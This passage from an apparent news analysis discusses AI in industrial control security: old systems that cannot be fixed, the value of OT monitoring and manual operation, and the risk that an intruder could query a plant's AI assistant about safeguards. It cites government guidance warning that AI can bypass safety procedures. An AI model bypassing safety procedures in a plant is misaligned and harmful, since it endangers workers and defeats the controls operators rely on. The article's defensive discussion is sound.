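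John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, doubts that many operators can follow the coalition's recommendations. He told The IT Nerd that the advice was good but that the industry had needed it 15 or 20 years ago. Operators can't easily replace many old systems, and they can't even separate some of them from the rest of the network without serious trouble. An AI model that found another hundred weaknesses in a plant with such systems might mainly add to the list of problems its engineers can't fix.

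Defenders can also limit the damage without repairing every weakness. Lee reports that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring of their OT contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Organisations that pay for such monitoring may be better at security in other ways, so monitoring probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Operators can also run the plant by hand, which works regardless of how much the attacker knows. But in a SANS survey that the coalition cites, only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

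Plant owners are adding AI to their operations for reasons unrelated to security. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* warns that models of the process can become less accurate over time and that AI can bypass safety procedures. Lee worries that automated decisions will make it harder to find out why something went wrong, when many owners already can't tell an attack from a malfunction. That would make a failed attack less likely to expose the attacker.

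An assistant with access to a plant's records may also help an attacker. Dragos emphasises that EmberAI keeps customers' data within their own environment, which should make it harder for outsiders to copy. That alone would not stop an intruder who had taken over an engineer's account from asking the assistant the same questions the engineer would. Owners who install such tools therefore need to decide which staff can ask about safeguards, and to log the questions.
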